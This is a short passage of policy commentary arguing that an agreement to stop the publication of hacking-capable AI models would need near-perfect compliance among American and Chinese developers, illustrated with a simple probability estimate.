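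The alternative is an agreement that includes the outsiders. American law can bind Amazon, which published Ergo, but only China's government can make rules for Moonshot and DeepSeek. It has some reason to, since a published hacking model works just as well against Chinese banks. But the agreement would need near-perfect compliance. If five developers are able to publish such a model and each is independently 90% likely to refrain, the chance that all five will refrain is only 59%.
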